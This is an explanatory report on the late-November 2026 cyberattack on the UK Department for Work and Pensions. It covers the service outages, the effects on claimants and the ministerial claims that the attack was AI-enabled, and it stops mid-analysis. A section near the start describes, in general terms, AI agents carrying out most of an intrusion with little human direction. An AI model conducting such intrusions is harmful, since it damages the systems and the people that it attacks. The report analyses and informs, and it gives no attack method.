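# The November 2026 cyberattack on the UK Department for Work and Pensions and Andy Burnham's statement that it was AI-enabled

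## Which institutions were involved, and what does "AI-enabled attack" mean?

A cyberattack in late November 2026 led the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the UK State Pension and most working-age benefits, to take its online benefit and pension services offline. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the attack was AI-enabled. He cited the speed and nature of the activity but published no technical evidence. The next day, Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the government had not named a suspect or said which agency had judged the attack to be AI-enabled, and that it was still unclear whether the attack had compromised personal data. Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that accounts for Universal Credit,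 the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, were back online by 3 December, but that the DWP had warned access might be intermittent at first.

### The department and its online services

DWP spends more than any other government department. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, puts the department's total expenditure for the year at £319.9 billion in its overview, *Department for Work & Pensions 2025-26* (2026). Pensions and benefits made up £311.2 billion of that, or about £850 million a day. The overview counts around 23 million recipients across Great Britain, while DWP's own *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) gives a figure of around 24.3 million, so the department pays roughly one person in three.

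The State Pension is the largest item, at £145.8 billion in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). About 13.2 million people were receiving it in August 2025, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *DWP benefit statistics* (2026). Spending on Universal Credit, the second-largest item, rose from £65.3 billion to £79.2 billion in one year, partly because DWP has been moving people onto it from the older benefits it replaces. Universal Credit matters in an attack on online systems because it is the benefit that claimants manage largely through an online account.

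The account includes a journal, where claimants exchange messages with staff and report changes in their circumstances. Universal Credit has 8.4 million claimants, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026), which cites The Independent. Self-employed claimants must also report their earnings every month, which they normally do online, according to a written answer by the minister Lilian Greenwood in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

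DWP's other online services do narrower jobs:

- Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit towards the extra costs of disability or long-term illness, has its own portal.
- For the State Pension, people can check the age at which they qualify and see a forecast of what they will get. Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, described both tools to MPs in January in the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The forecast depends on National Insurance records, which belong to the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, so the service relies on another department's data.
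- Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes, takes applications online.
- Tell Us Once lets a bereaved family report a death to most of government in one go. Faisal (2026), in *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge*, lists it among the services that the outage disrupted.

Taking these services offline does not stop payments. DWP makes about 2.5 million a day, and it said that regular ones would continue. The online services are mostly used to send information from claimants to the department. The National Audit Office notes that DWP relies on claimants to supply this accurately and on time, particularly when their circumstances change. While the accounts are closed, DWP can keep paying people based on the latest information it holds. A long outage would presumably make payments less accurate well before it stopped any, and people who had not yet claimed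 would have no existing payments to rely on.

### The bodies that responded

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) named two partners in its first public notice, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026), published on the morning of 27 November. One was the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC advises public bodies and private companies on cyber security, takes their reports of attacks, and helps with the serious ones. The police and the National Crime Agency pursue suspects, as the NCSC does not arrest or prosecute anyone.

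The other was the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which coordinates the response to cyber incidents across departments. Much of the reason for having a central body is to check quickly whether the people who attacked one department are also inside another. On 27 November the Prime Minister's office said it had no evidence that a "malicious actor" had targeted other departments (Pylas, 2026, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*).

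Another department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is responsible for policy on government cyber security. Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, told the Commons in June 2025 that DSIT would take on this role, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. DSIT's annual report for 2025-26 describes a new Government Cyber Unit and a Government Cyber Action Plan backed by £210 million. By November 2026 McFadden was Work and Pensions Secretary, and so was responsible for the department under attack.

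The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It does not investigate break-ins. Burnham credited its creation to Rishi Sunak's time as Prime Minister. On 30 November, he read MPs two passages from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. They concern AI companies using AI to build their next models, and whether people will be able to oversee and control the results. Neither passage mentions DWP. The government has not said who judged the attack to be AI-enabled, so the judgement can't be assumed to be AISI's or the NCSC's.

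Burnham was speaking to the House of Commons Liaison Committee. Beyond the Vote's *Liaison Committee (Commons)* explains that the committee consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees and questions the Prime Minister about policy, usually three times a year. This was Burnham's first appearance. The official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), runs to 71 questions, and the chair, Dame Meg Hillier, raised the DWP attack first. Such sessions let MPs press a Prime Minister on the record, but they are poorly suited to examining technical evidence. The first follow-up, also from Hillier, was about advice to claimants rather than how anyone knew that AI was involved.

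### What "AI-enabled" can mean

An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which AI tools did some of the work, even if very little. In most intrusions, the attackers learn about the target, find a way in, move from the first system they reach to others that hold something valuable, and then copy, alter or lock what they find there. AI can contribute to any of these stages.

In a more limited AI-enabled attack, a person decides on and carries out each step, using a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a convincing email to a member of staff, summarising public information about an organisation's suppliers, or fixing a script that will not run. Much of this happens before anyone touches the target's systems, so defenders may see no difference from an attack without AI.

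Further along the range, AI speeds up attacks by carrying out steps that attackers already know how to do. It might check a large number of systems for known weaknesses, or adapt existing attack code to a particular setup. A person still directs the operation, but defenders have less time between the first sign of trouble and serious damage. Martin reports that shortly before the DWP incident the NCSC was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but stressed that they were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. That description fits this part of the range, or the one below it.

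At the far end of the range, an AI agent carries out most of the intrusion. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task with many steps, with little or no human direction between steps. A person chooses the target and may approve a few decisions. The agent tries something, reads the result and picks what to try next, and its operator can run many copies at once. This end of the range worries people most because the supply of skilled hackers is no longer the main limit on the number of attacks.

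The lower boundary of "AI-enabled" is fuzzy, since attackers have used fast automated scanners and scripts without AI for decades. The amount of work AI did also doesn't determine how sophisticated the attack was. An AI agent might get in through an old flaw that the victim should have fixed years ago. An attack by a human expert who used a model only once, to find a flaw nobody knew about, could be harder to stop.

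The word "enabled" can mean that AI helped, or that the attack could not have happened without AI. The second claim is much stronger, because it requires some idea of what these attackers could have done without AI. Burnham's opening answers to the committee do not commit him to it. Martin points out that Burnham also did not say whether AI had assisted human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself. His statement is therefore compatible with most of the range of AI involvement, although a judgement based on speed fits the faster kinds of attack better than it fits a chatbot-written email.

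### Four separate questions

Coverage of the attack, and some of the politicians discussing it, confused four separate questions: whether there was an attack, whether AI was used, who did it, and whether data was taken. Hillier called it a "very worrying AI attack" within moments of Burnham's first answer. Faisal wrote that the government had for the first time "formally attributed" a major attack on a state department to AI tools. In cyber security, attribution means judging who carried out an attack, so an attack cannot be attributed to a tool.

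The claim that there was an attack is the best supported of the four. On 27 November DWP called it a "cyber incident", a term that also covers accidents and faults. The next day it confirmed a deliberate cyberattack and described it, in the statement Pylas quotes, as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems". The word "attempt" leaves open how far the attackers got. Millions of people lost access to their accounts because DWP itself switched the services off as a precaution, so the outage shows how seriously the department took the threat but gives little indication of what the attackers achieved.

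Ministers gave the public only a one-line reason for saying that AI was used. McFadden told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI tools. He and Burnham may well have seen good evidence, but in early December outsiders could not check the claim as they could with a published technical report. Confirming that AI was used would also not establish which of the meanings above applied.

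As of 1 December, the government had not named anyone as responsible for the attack. Criminal gangs, foreign states and lone individuals can all get capable AI tools, so confirming that the attacker used AI would not point to any one of them.

The most important question for claimants is whether the attackers took personal data. Burnham said there was "no evidence at this point" that they had. DWP said it had so far seen "no evidence of customer data loss", but acknowledged that some of the affected systems held personal data. Both statements describe an investigation a few days old, and how reassuring they are depends on how complete the department's records of activity on its systems are and how much of them the investigators had examined. The words "loss" and "taken" also may not cover an intruder reading a record without copying it. About a minute after his first remark, Burnham advised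 claimants not to worry and said "we think" that "people's data has been protected", but he offered no new evidence for this stronger claim.

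## What happened to the department's systems, and when?

DWP shut down its online services, probably late on Thursday 26 November, after noticing suspicious activity in its systems. Some staff systems returned the next day. Universal Credit came back online on about 2 December, when the pension and PIP services were still down. DWP has not published a full timeline, so this account relies on its short public statements and on press reports, which disagree on some points.

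### The sequence of events

- Wednesday 25 November: DWP detected suspicious activity in the evening, according to Faisal. Most other reports put the detection a day later.
- Thursday 26 November: DWP first detected the incident at night, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report by Pylas. The charity Citizens Advice, in *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, also dates the attack to this day.
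- Friday 27 November: At 8.11am the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it had taken some online services offline. Internal systems came back during the day so that staff could work, according to ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian.
- Saturday 28 November: DWP confirmed that the incident was a deliberate cyberattack. The public portal was still offline.
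- Sunday 29 November: DWP updated its notice to say that it had no evidence of customer data loss but was still investigating, according to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*.
- Monday 30 November: Burnham told MPs that the attack was AI-enabled. The outage was in its fourth day, according to Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), which cites The Guardian.
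- Tuesday 1 December: The public services were still down and the government had given no date for their return.
- Wednesday 2 December: The online platform for Universal Credit was working again, but those for pensions and PIP were not, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026).
- Monday 7 December: DWP confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that the Universal Credit platform was back.

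### When the services went down

Reports disagree about the day of the shutdown. Martin and Faisal date it to Thursday 26 November, as does Constantin (2026) in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*. Bot Mutiny, again citing The Guardian, gives Friday 27 November. ThreatRoundup summarises an earlier Guardian report that the portal went down on Thursday, so the newspaper's coverage seems to have varied.

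In a notice published at 8.11am on Friday, DWP said it had already taken the services offline. If the shutdown happened that day, it was therefore within the first eight hours or so. DWP did not give a day or time for the shutdown in the notice or in the written answer that UK Parliament published on 7 December.

The most likely explanation is that DWP began disconnecting services on Thursday night and most claimants found out on Friday morning. Thursday would then be the date of the department's decision, and Friday the first full day without the services. Press counts of the days also fit this explanation. Monday was the "fourth day" if Friday was the first, and Wednesday 2 December was six days after Thursday.

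The time of the first detection matters more, because it affects how long the attackers had before DWP tried to cut them off. They may have had most of a day if the first signs came on Wednesday evening, as Faisal says, whereas DWP acted within hours if the signs came on Thursday evening. The Thursday time has better support. The Associated Press gives it, and Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a digest of press coverage, cites Euronews and City AM for it.

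The Wednesday date may be a mistake. A reporter writing about Friday's outage could correctly have said that DWP detected the activity "the previous evening", and someone who later moved the shutdown to Thursday could have kept the phrase, which would then point to Wednesday. This is a guess. DWP could settle the date of detection by publishing the time of its first alert, but that time would not show when the attackers got in, since intruders can be inside a network for some time before anyone notices them.

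### From "cyber incident" to "cyberattack"

At first, on Friday morning, the department referred only to "a cyber incident affecting our systems" and did not name the services it had closed. It said that "some" services were offline, while the BBC reported that nearly all were, according to *DWP takes online services offline after cyber incident* (O'Sullivan, 2026). O'Sullivan wrote shortly before noon that there was no indication of a hack.

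On Friday, Downing Street did not rule out a hack, according to Semblen. David Knott, a former UK government chief technology officer, told the BBC's Newsnight that he had a "strong suspicion" it was an attack, before DWP confirmed the attack on Saturday.

A day's delay in calling it an attack is not surprising, because in the first hours security staff may see odd behaviour on a system without knowing whether an intruder, a faulty update or a colleague caused it. They can reasonably disconnect the system before they find out, since waiting would give an intruder more time.

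In the answer of 7 December, the minister Lilian Greenwood referred to suspicious activity "within our systems". This suggests the attackers got further than a login page, though the phrase could also cover repeated failed attempts that DWP's monitoring detected. According to KBY Technologies, the public did not know as of 1 December how the attackers had got in.

### Why the department disconnected itself

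Greenwood's answer also gives the best official explanation of the shutdown. After identifying the suspicious activity, DWP followed "well-rehearsed plans" and took the affected services offline to protect the public and reduce the risk to personal data. Officials had therefore decided before the attack that they were willing to close these services in an emergency.

The reasoning behind such plans is that an attacker working over the internet needs a connection to send instructions to the systems they have reached and to copy data out. Public online services are an obvious route in because they have to accept connections from almost anyone. Closing them cuts off an attacker who depends on that route and stops anyone from using stolen passwords to log in as a claimant.

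A shutdown also helps investigators, who look for traces of the attackers in records of logins, commands and data transfers. While the public services are closed, millions of ordinary visits no longer add to those records, and an attacker who has lost access can't delete them. Before reopening, the department needs to find out how the attackers got in, close that route, and check that they haven't left themselves another. If it reconnects too early, it may have to start again.

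According to ThreatRoundup, the Guardian reported that DWP's internal systems "came back" on Friday, which implies that staff had also lost access to them, at least for a few hours. DWP has not said whether it disconnected those systems deliberately as part of its first response. If it did, the reason may be that closing the website does not remove an attacker who has another way in, such as a staff account or a supplier's connection.

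Closing the department's services for a false alarm causes a lot of disruption, but staff can take information by phone and correct many of the delays later. Leaving them open during a real attack could be worse, because the department may lose bank details or medical information that it can never get back. With little information on the first night, closing the services was probably the right decision, even if the attackers turn out to have achieved very little.

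Several facts support DWP's account that most of the outage was a precaution and not damage by the attackers:

- Payments continued. This means little for Friday 27 November, because DWP insiders told The Guardian that the department had already sent that day's payments earlier in the week, according to Semblen. But Martin reported on 1 December that payments were still going out, which is better evidence that the systems behind them worked.
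- Some staff systems were back within about a day. A department that had to rebuild its internal systems would usually need longer.
- DWP has not reported that the attackers deleted or locked anything. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt the victim's files and demand money to unlock them, and the victim often has to restore its systems from backups. No group had claimed the DWP attack by 29 November, according to ThreatRoundup.

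The evidence is still incomplete, and nearly all of it comes from the department itself. Precaution explains the first night's closures well, but it explains less fully why some services were still closed a week later. By then, DWP might have been doing further checks, repairing damage, or replacing parts of the system it no longer trusted, and claimants who could not log in had no way to tell which.

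The length of the outage does little to distinguish them, because it also depends on how much there is to check. KBY Technologies describes a similar shutdown in Canada, where the foreign ministry first detected unauthorised activity on 25 November. The government took an online system for import and export permits offline and restored it on 28 November. DWP's services are much larger and draw on records from several benefits, so a longer closure does not necessarily mean the attack did more damage.

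KBY Technologies, citing The Register, reports that McFadden would not commit to fully disclosing the attack's scope and origin, saying that too much detail could help future attackers.

### How the services came back

DWP restored systems for its staff before those for the public. By 1 December some internal systems were working, including the ones staff use to administer Universal Credit, according to the same report in The Register. It is not clear whether these were among the systems that returned on Friday or came back over the following days.

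Restoring staff systems first let DWP handle some tasks by phone or in person that claimants normally do online. According to Greenwood's answer, self-employed people, for example, reported their earnings at a jobcentre or to a case manager while the website was closed. Restoring staff systems first also carries less risk, because a department can limit an internal system to known users and computers more easily than a public website.

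In a phased recovery, the public platform for Universal Credit probably returned between the evening of Tuesday 1 December and the early afternoon of Wednesday 2 December. KBY Technologies still listed DWP's public services as offline at 7.21pm on Tuesday, and AIAIAI.FYI reported at 1pm UK time the next day that the platform had returned.

DWP still could not verify the identities of new claimants online, according to Carter (2026), in *Universal Credit Website Back Online*. Citizens Advice guidance on 3 December told people that they should be able to log in or make a new claim, and to try again later if they could not. Both can be true if new claimants could fill in the form but had to prove their identity another way. The service was roughly back to normal for existing claimants, apart from the intermittent access, but somewhat less fully restored for new ones.

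The other services took longer. Semblen, citing the BBC and The Guardian, also has pensions and PIP offline on 2 December. On 3 December Peters reported that not everything was back, and Citizens Advice warned that other benefit and pension systems might not be available straight away. Besides Universal Credit, the State Pension and PIP, its list of affected benefits included:

- Pension Credit
- Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance, which help with the costs of disability
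- Carer's Allowance
- new style Jobseeker's Allowance and new style Employment and Support Allowance, for people who are out of work or too ill to work and have paid enough National Insurance

The charity also listed Tell Us Once as affected, and named only Universal Credit as coming back. Greenwood confirmed in an answer four days later that self-employed claimants could submit their earnings online again. The question was only about self-employed people, so the answer does not show whether the pension and PIP services had returned by 7 December.

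DWP has not explained why it restored Universal Credit first. It probably did so because Universal Credit claimants depend most on an online account, so each extra day offline created more work for staff. The system may also have been the easiest to check.

### What DWP has said about stolen data

In its first notice, on Friday 27 November, DWP only reminded people that it would never message them to ask for bank details or to get them to click on links. It did not say whether the attackers had taken data. ABC News reported that by Saturday DWP was saying it had no evidence that anyone's personal details had been compromised.

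In a more precise update on Sunday 29 November, DWP wrote that "at present" there was no evidence of customer data loss, but that it was still investigating "whether any information has been accessed or removed". Martin reported that some of the affected systems held personal data.

The investigation into whether "any information" was "accessed" is broader than DWP's reassurance that it had no evidence of "customer data loss". Customer data covers only information about claimants and pensioners, while "any information" could also include staff records, passwords, or technical details of the department's network, which might help with a later attack. "Accessed" covers reading as well as copying. DWP could therefore find that the attackers had read internal documents and still truthfully say that it had no evidence of customer data loss.

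The shutdown protected data only once it took effect. Investigators need to establish what the attackers could reach before then, and whether they copied any data out. A very large transfer may stand out in network traffic records, but a transfer of a few files could easily pass for normal use. This is another reason the time of the first intrusion matters, and DWP has not published it.

Greenwood's answer on 7 December did not report any result from the investigation. It described the shutdown as a way to reduce the risk to personal data, but did not repeat the earlier statement that there was no evidence of a loss. This may not be significant, because the question was about the effect on self-employed people.

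## How did the outage affect claimants and staff?

Most claimants were still paid during the outage but could not deal with DWP in the usual way. The outage was harder on people who needed to contact the department that week, for example to make a claim or to report a rent increase or a relative's death.

### What stopped and what continued

People who tried to log in got an error message, according to Inquisitr. In its first notice, on 27 November, the Department for Work and Pensions told them to try again later and gave no phone number. Jobcentres and phone lines stayed open, as AIAIAI.FYI reported, and they took over much of the work that the website normally does. By 30 November Citizens Advice had published guidance on what to do instead. With a detail from Carter on identity checks, the alternatives were:

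| Task | What people could do during the outage |
|---|---|
| Start a claim for Universal Credit and most other benefits | Keep trying online, then ask DWP to backdate the claim |
| Start a claim for PIP, Disability Living Allowance or Attendance Allowance | Claim by phone |
| Report a change in circumstances | Phone DWP |
| Report self-employed earnings | Phone the helpline or go to a jobcentre |
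| Prove identity for a new Universal Credit claim | Speak to staff by phone or at a jobcentre |

Citizens Advice lists the Universal Credit helpline's hours as 8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday. If the helpline kept to those hours, a claimant who first tried to log in on Saturday could use neither the website nor the phone until Monday.

The people who use Tell Us Once are often not claimants. Without it, a bereaved family could wait or contact each part of government separately. If they waited, DWP might go on paying a pension until it learned of the death, and the family might then have to sort out the overpayment.

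### One case: reporting self-employed earnings

The best-documented replacement for an online service involved self-employed people on Universal Credit. Plaid Cymru MP Ann Davies asked what assessment the department had made of the attack's effect on them. UK Parliament published Lilian Greenwood's answer on 7 December.

An employee on Universal Credit does not normally have to report wages, because the employer sends payroll figures to HM Revenue & Customs, which shares them with DWP. Nobody sends DWP equivalent monthly figures for a self-employed person, so the claimant has to. Take a hypothetical decorator whose monthly reporting period ended on Saturday 28 November:

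1. In a normal month, the decorator logs in and enters the money that came into the business and the money that went out on expenses. DWP uses the difference to work out the month's payment.
2. This time the decorator can't log in, and DWP can't work out the right payment without the figures.
3. From Monday, the decorator can phone the helpline, take the figures to a jobcentre, or give them to a case manager who calls.
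4. A member of staff takes down the income and expenses, and DWP processes the payment.
5. By the time the next report is due, the online form is working again.

The member of staff needs to know both the decorator's income and expenses. Universal Credit generally falls by 55p for each extra £1 of earnings. If the decorator forgot to mention £500 of paint and van costs during a hurried phone call, the payment could be up to £275 too low. An online form that asks for expenses separately makes that mistake less likely.

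Greenwood said these arrangements were meant to make sure that payments "were processed as usual". Paying this group therefore depended on DWP collecting the information another way, within a few days, from people who may have been at work when the case manager rang. DWP may well have managed this for nearly everyone, but Greenwood only described the procedure and gave no figures for how many people reported their earnings this way or how many DWP failed to reach. The answer is good evidence of what the department set out to do, but only weak evidence of how well it worked.

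### Did anyone miss a payment?

DWP said in its notice of 27 November that the incident had not affected regular payments of benefits and pensions, which would arrive "as normal". It repeated this in a written answer on 7 December.

According to Carter, Pat McFadden told the Commons on 30 November that any missed payments in recent days had nothing to do with the attack. This suggests he had heard of some, or at least expected MPs to ask about missed payments. Carter's article is a second-hand account of the debate and does not include any reason he gave for ruling out a connection.

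The next day Steve Darling, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked how many DWP payments had been missed on each day since 26 November, broken down by type. UK Parliament published the reply from the minister Sir Stephen Timms on 7 December, after a holding answer. Timms repeated the line about regular payments and told anyone with "delays or issues with payments" to call the helplines. He gave no figures, and did not say that the number was zero or that DWP could not work it out.

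There is also little evidence that the attack caused people to miss payments. Darling assumed in the question that people had missed payments but did not cite a case. Citizens Advice has a section for people who are missing a payment, which shows that the charity thought they would need advice, but not that the attack was the reason their payments were missing. Neither source gives a date, amount or type of benefit that anyone could check against DWP's records.

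Some missed payments would be normal in any week. If only one in 10,000 of DWP's roughly 2.5 million daily payments went wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a closed bank account, 250 people a day would be without their money. During a cyberattack, they would naturally suspect the attack. McFadden could therefore be right even if every report of a missed payment was true. Checking this would require the daily number of missed payments both during the outage and in an ordinary week, but Darling asked for only one of those figures.

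A widespread payment failure is very unlikely. If even 5% of payments had failed, about 125,000 people a day would have gone unpaid, and landlords, food banks and MPs would have noticed almost immediately. A smaller problem is harder to rule out, partly because Universal Credit claimants had lost access to the online accounts that normally show how much DWP will pay them.

DWP's statement also does not cover every way the attack could have affected payments. "Regular" payments presumably exclude the first payment on a new claim, which could be late if the person could not apply or prove their identity. Payments could also have arrived on time but for the wrong amount without contradicting the statement.

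### Extra work for staff

DWP put 600 extra staff on its phone lines from Monday 30 November, according to Semblen, which cites the BBC and The Guardian. The department is unlikely to have recruited and trained 600 people over a weekend, so it presumably moved most of them from other work, which would have been delayed.

Whether 600 people were enough depends on how many people called. If each of the 600 handled 20 calls a day, which is only a guess, they could take 12,000 calls. If 1% of Universal Credit claimants phoned on the same day, they would make 84,000 calls, and pensioners and people on disability benefits would add more. The existing staff would have answered many of these, but it made sense for Citizens Advice to tell people what to do if they couldn't get through.

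In addition to the calls, case managers had to collect earnings figures one claimant at a time. After the Universal Credit website came back on about 2 December, staff still had to check new claimants' identity documents themselves. Carter reported that DWP had given no timetable for a full return to normal. Some of the work probably outlasted the outage, because staff would have to decide on backdating requests and sort out changes reported late.

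In a 3 December answer published by UK Parliament, Greenwood told Andrew Snowden, a Conservative MP, that DWP had not estimated its overall costs from the incident. She said the priority was restoring services. That is reasonable a week into an incident, though the extra staff time should be fairly easy to count later.

### Backdating and sanctions

DWP said people who could not claim during the outage would be able to have new claims backdated once services returned. Citizens Advice said that for most benefits this meant getting support from the day a person first tried to claim. It advised claimants to try every day and write down when they did. With the website offline, the department might have no record of those attempts, so a claimant's own notes could be the best evidence.

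Backdating protects the amount someone receives but does not speed up payment. A person with no savings who lost their job on 26 November still had to get through the following week. Citizens Advice told people in urgent hardship to call DWP.

According to the charity's guidance, however, people cannot backdate claims for PIP, Disability Living Allowance or Attendance Allowance. They could still avoid losing money by claiming by phone, but only if they knew this and could get through. Someone who waited for the PIP website to return, as DWP's first notice might have led them to do, could have lost money for each day they waited. Citizens Advice told callers who could not get through to note the time and how long they had waited.

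By 3 December, according to Peters, DWP was saying that nobody would lose money because of things they could not do during the outage. If the department applies that promise generously, it should cover a disabled person who spent two days trying to get through. It is less clear whether it covers someone who never phoned because they did not know they could.

DWP made a similar promise about sanctions, which are benefit cuts for failing to do something the department requires, such as attending an appointment. *Benefit and pension services offline after DWP cyber attack* (Peters, 2026) reported on 29 November that DWP would not cut benefits for missed appointments. Carter adds that the promise also covered people who could not update their circumstances online. Jobcentres were open throughout, but many claimants find out about appointments through their online journal, and without it they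 might not have known they had one.

Citizens Advice says the promise applies to things people could not do "because of the cyber attack". DWP may later have to decide whether the attack was the reason, so the charity told people reporting changes to write down what they said, who they spoke to and when.

A promise not to sanction people also does not settle what happens to overpayments. If a claimant's partner moved in on 28 November, reducing the claimant's entitlement, and the claimant could not report it in time, DWP may have paid them too much and may later want the difference back. The department could recover it without breaking either promise, because the claimant was not entitled to that money. For someone who has already spent it, the effect on their household budget might feel much like a sanction.

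### Scam messages

Fraudsters could exploit the attack without any stolen data. Millions of people knew that something had gone wrong at DWP and many were worried about their money, so a text message offering to "restore" a payment would have seemed plausible. *DWP cyber attack prompts warning over scam texts to claimants* (Young, 2026) reported a finance expert's warning on 1 December that criminals might pose as the department. The expert did not report that claimants had already lost money.

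Citizens Advice said that DWP will never ask for personal or financial information by text or email, a broader statement than the department's own reminder about messages.

Neither version covers phone calls, which the outage made more confusing. Case managers were ringing self-employed claimants to ask about their income and expenses, as a fraudster might, and claimants could not log in to their journals to check whether a call was genuine. The safest response was to hang up and ring the official helpline, but its lines were already busy.

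On 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the BBC that people might consider opening a second bank account to "add a bit of resilience", according to Semblen, citing Anadolu Agency and The Guardian. This would have done little for claimants in this outage. A second account with money in it is useful if a bank's systems fail, but it does not help claimants reach DWP, and many people on low incomes have no spare money to put in one.

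## What exactly did Burnham and his ministers say about AI?

On Monday 30 November, ministers made all their known claims about AI's part in the attack, some more firmly than others. Burnham told MPs that the activity "does indicate" the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it. His office and the Work and Pensions Secretary, Pat McFadden, used weaker wording.

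The claim that the attack was AI-enabled seems to have been new on Monday. On Sunday, Education Secretary Lucy Powell warned on Sky News that attacks on government departments could become "potentially more frequent", according to The News International's *UK senior minister warns of risk of more cyber-attacks* (2026). DWP updated its public notice the same day without mentioning AI.

### The exchange at the committee

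Faisal gives the fullest quotation of Burnham's first words on AI, which came in his answer to the committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier. Burnham began with "What I can say" and told her that investigations had gone on over the weekend. He then said the "speed and nature" of what the government saw when it noticed the attack "does indicate that this was an attack enabled using AI tools".

Burnham worded this fairly carefully. He gave a reason for his conclusion and limited that reason to what people saw when the attack became apparent. The attackers may have got in earlier and by slower means, which his sentence does not cover. "What I can say" could mean that he knew more than he was free to tell, or just that the investigation was only a few days old.

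Martin reports that Burnham said later in the same answer, "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". He gave no further reason. By the time Hillier moved on to advice for claimants, she was already calling it an "AI attack", and nobody had yet asked how the government knew.

Another member of the committee, Liam Byrne, asked how Burnham would upgrade the country's defences against "AI-enabled attacks". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript of this exchange. Most of Burnham's reply was about a letter from the AI Security Institute and his plans for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He returned to the attack once, saying that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, a figure he said "does relate to the DWP".

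Burnham did not explain how the figure relates to DWP. The attack may be one of the reports in the count, or he may only have meant that it was part of a trend. Such a trend makes AI use by the DWP attackers less surprising, but it is not evidence about what they did. Byrne then asked whether AI companies would accept the safety principles Burnham had just set out, so the conversation moved away from DWP again.

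### The statements side by side

The Prime Minister's Office published its own account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), at 3.14pm that afternoon. Constantin reports that McFadden made his statement to the Commons after Burnham had spoken, and quotes McFadden's sentence on AI directly. The table is ordered from the firmest wording to the weakest.

| Who and when | What they said about AI | What it amounts to |
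|---|---|---|
| Burnham, later in his first answer, 30 November | "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack" | A statement of fact |
| McFadden, in the Commons, 30 November | "We believe" it was a "deliberate and malicious attack enabled by AI tools" | The government's opinion |
| Burnham, at the start of the same answer, 30 November | The speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" an attack using AI tools | A conclusion from evidence |
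| Downing Street, in its press release, 30 November | The speed and nature of the attack "suggested it was enabled by AI tools" | A more tentative conclusion |
| DWP, in its public notice, last updated 29 November | Nothing | No claim |

The order in the middle of the table is debatable. KBY Technologies, working from The Register's reports, wrote that McFadden "went further" than Burnham. McFadden's "we believe" is stronger than "does indicate", because it commits the government to a view, but weaker than "we are confirming".

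McFadden's "we believe" may reflect the way he talks about a live investigation more than any particular doubt about AI. The phrase also covered the words "deliberate and malicious", and DWP had already confirmed on Saturday that the attack was deliberate, so he was using "believe" for at least one thing that his department treated as settled. The weaker wording could still matter, because he spoke after the Prime Minister, is responsible for the department, and could easily have repeated the Prime Minister's confirmation.

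The Downing Street press release recounts what Burnham told the committee, so "suggested" is a paraphrase of him, not an independent judgement. His staff kept his reason, "the speed and nature", almost word for word, and his point that investigations were still going on, but they chose a slightly milder verb and left out the confirmation.

Burnham, McFadden and the Downing Street press office all made statements on the same afternoon, presumably relying on the same briefing. Any error in that briefing would have affected all three statements, so they should not count as three separate pieces of evidence.

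DWP's notice did not mention AI, but little can be inferred from that. The department last updated it the day before Burnham spoke, and wrote it for people who wanted to know whether their money would arrive, not what software the attackers used. McFadden heads DWP, so he had in effect given the department's view, but the notice still did not include it on the evening of 1 December, when KBY Technologies described the page.

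The minister Lilian Greenwood did not mention AI in her written answers of 3 and 7 December, but the MPs had asked about costs and self-employed claimants, so she had no particular reason to.

The ministers used the verbs "indicate", "suggest" and "believe", which don't show how likely they thought it was that the attackers had used AI. British intelligence assessments normally use a fixed scale of likelihood, on which "likely" means a chance of roughly 55% to 75% and "almost certain" means 95% or more. None of the three verbs is on that scale. A listener could reasonably have taken "does indicate" to mean anything from a little better than even to nearly sure.

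Canada's government made a similar claim on the same day. Its Office of the Chief Information Officer wrote that unauthorised activity in government networks "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools". KBY Technologies, which quotes the statement, considers it more careful than the British one. It is more careful than "we are confirming", but about as firm as Downing Street's "suggested". The Canadian wording is clearer in one respect, because it mentions who used the tools, while the British phrase "enabled by AI tools" does not.

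### From "does indicate" to "we are confirming"

An indication is a reason to think something is true. A confirmation normally follows a check, such as recovering the attackers' software and finding that it sends requests to an AI model. Burnham moved from indication to confirmation in a single answer without mentioning any such check. This has a few possible explanations.

Burnham may have used "confirm" as politicians often do, to mean making something official, without implying that he had verified it. A minister might confirm the date of an election in this sense. If so, Burnham was putting on record the government's assessment he had just given, that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI. His two sentences would then be consistent, although a listener would easily miss the consistency.

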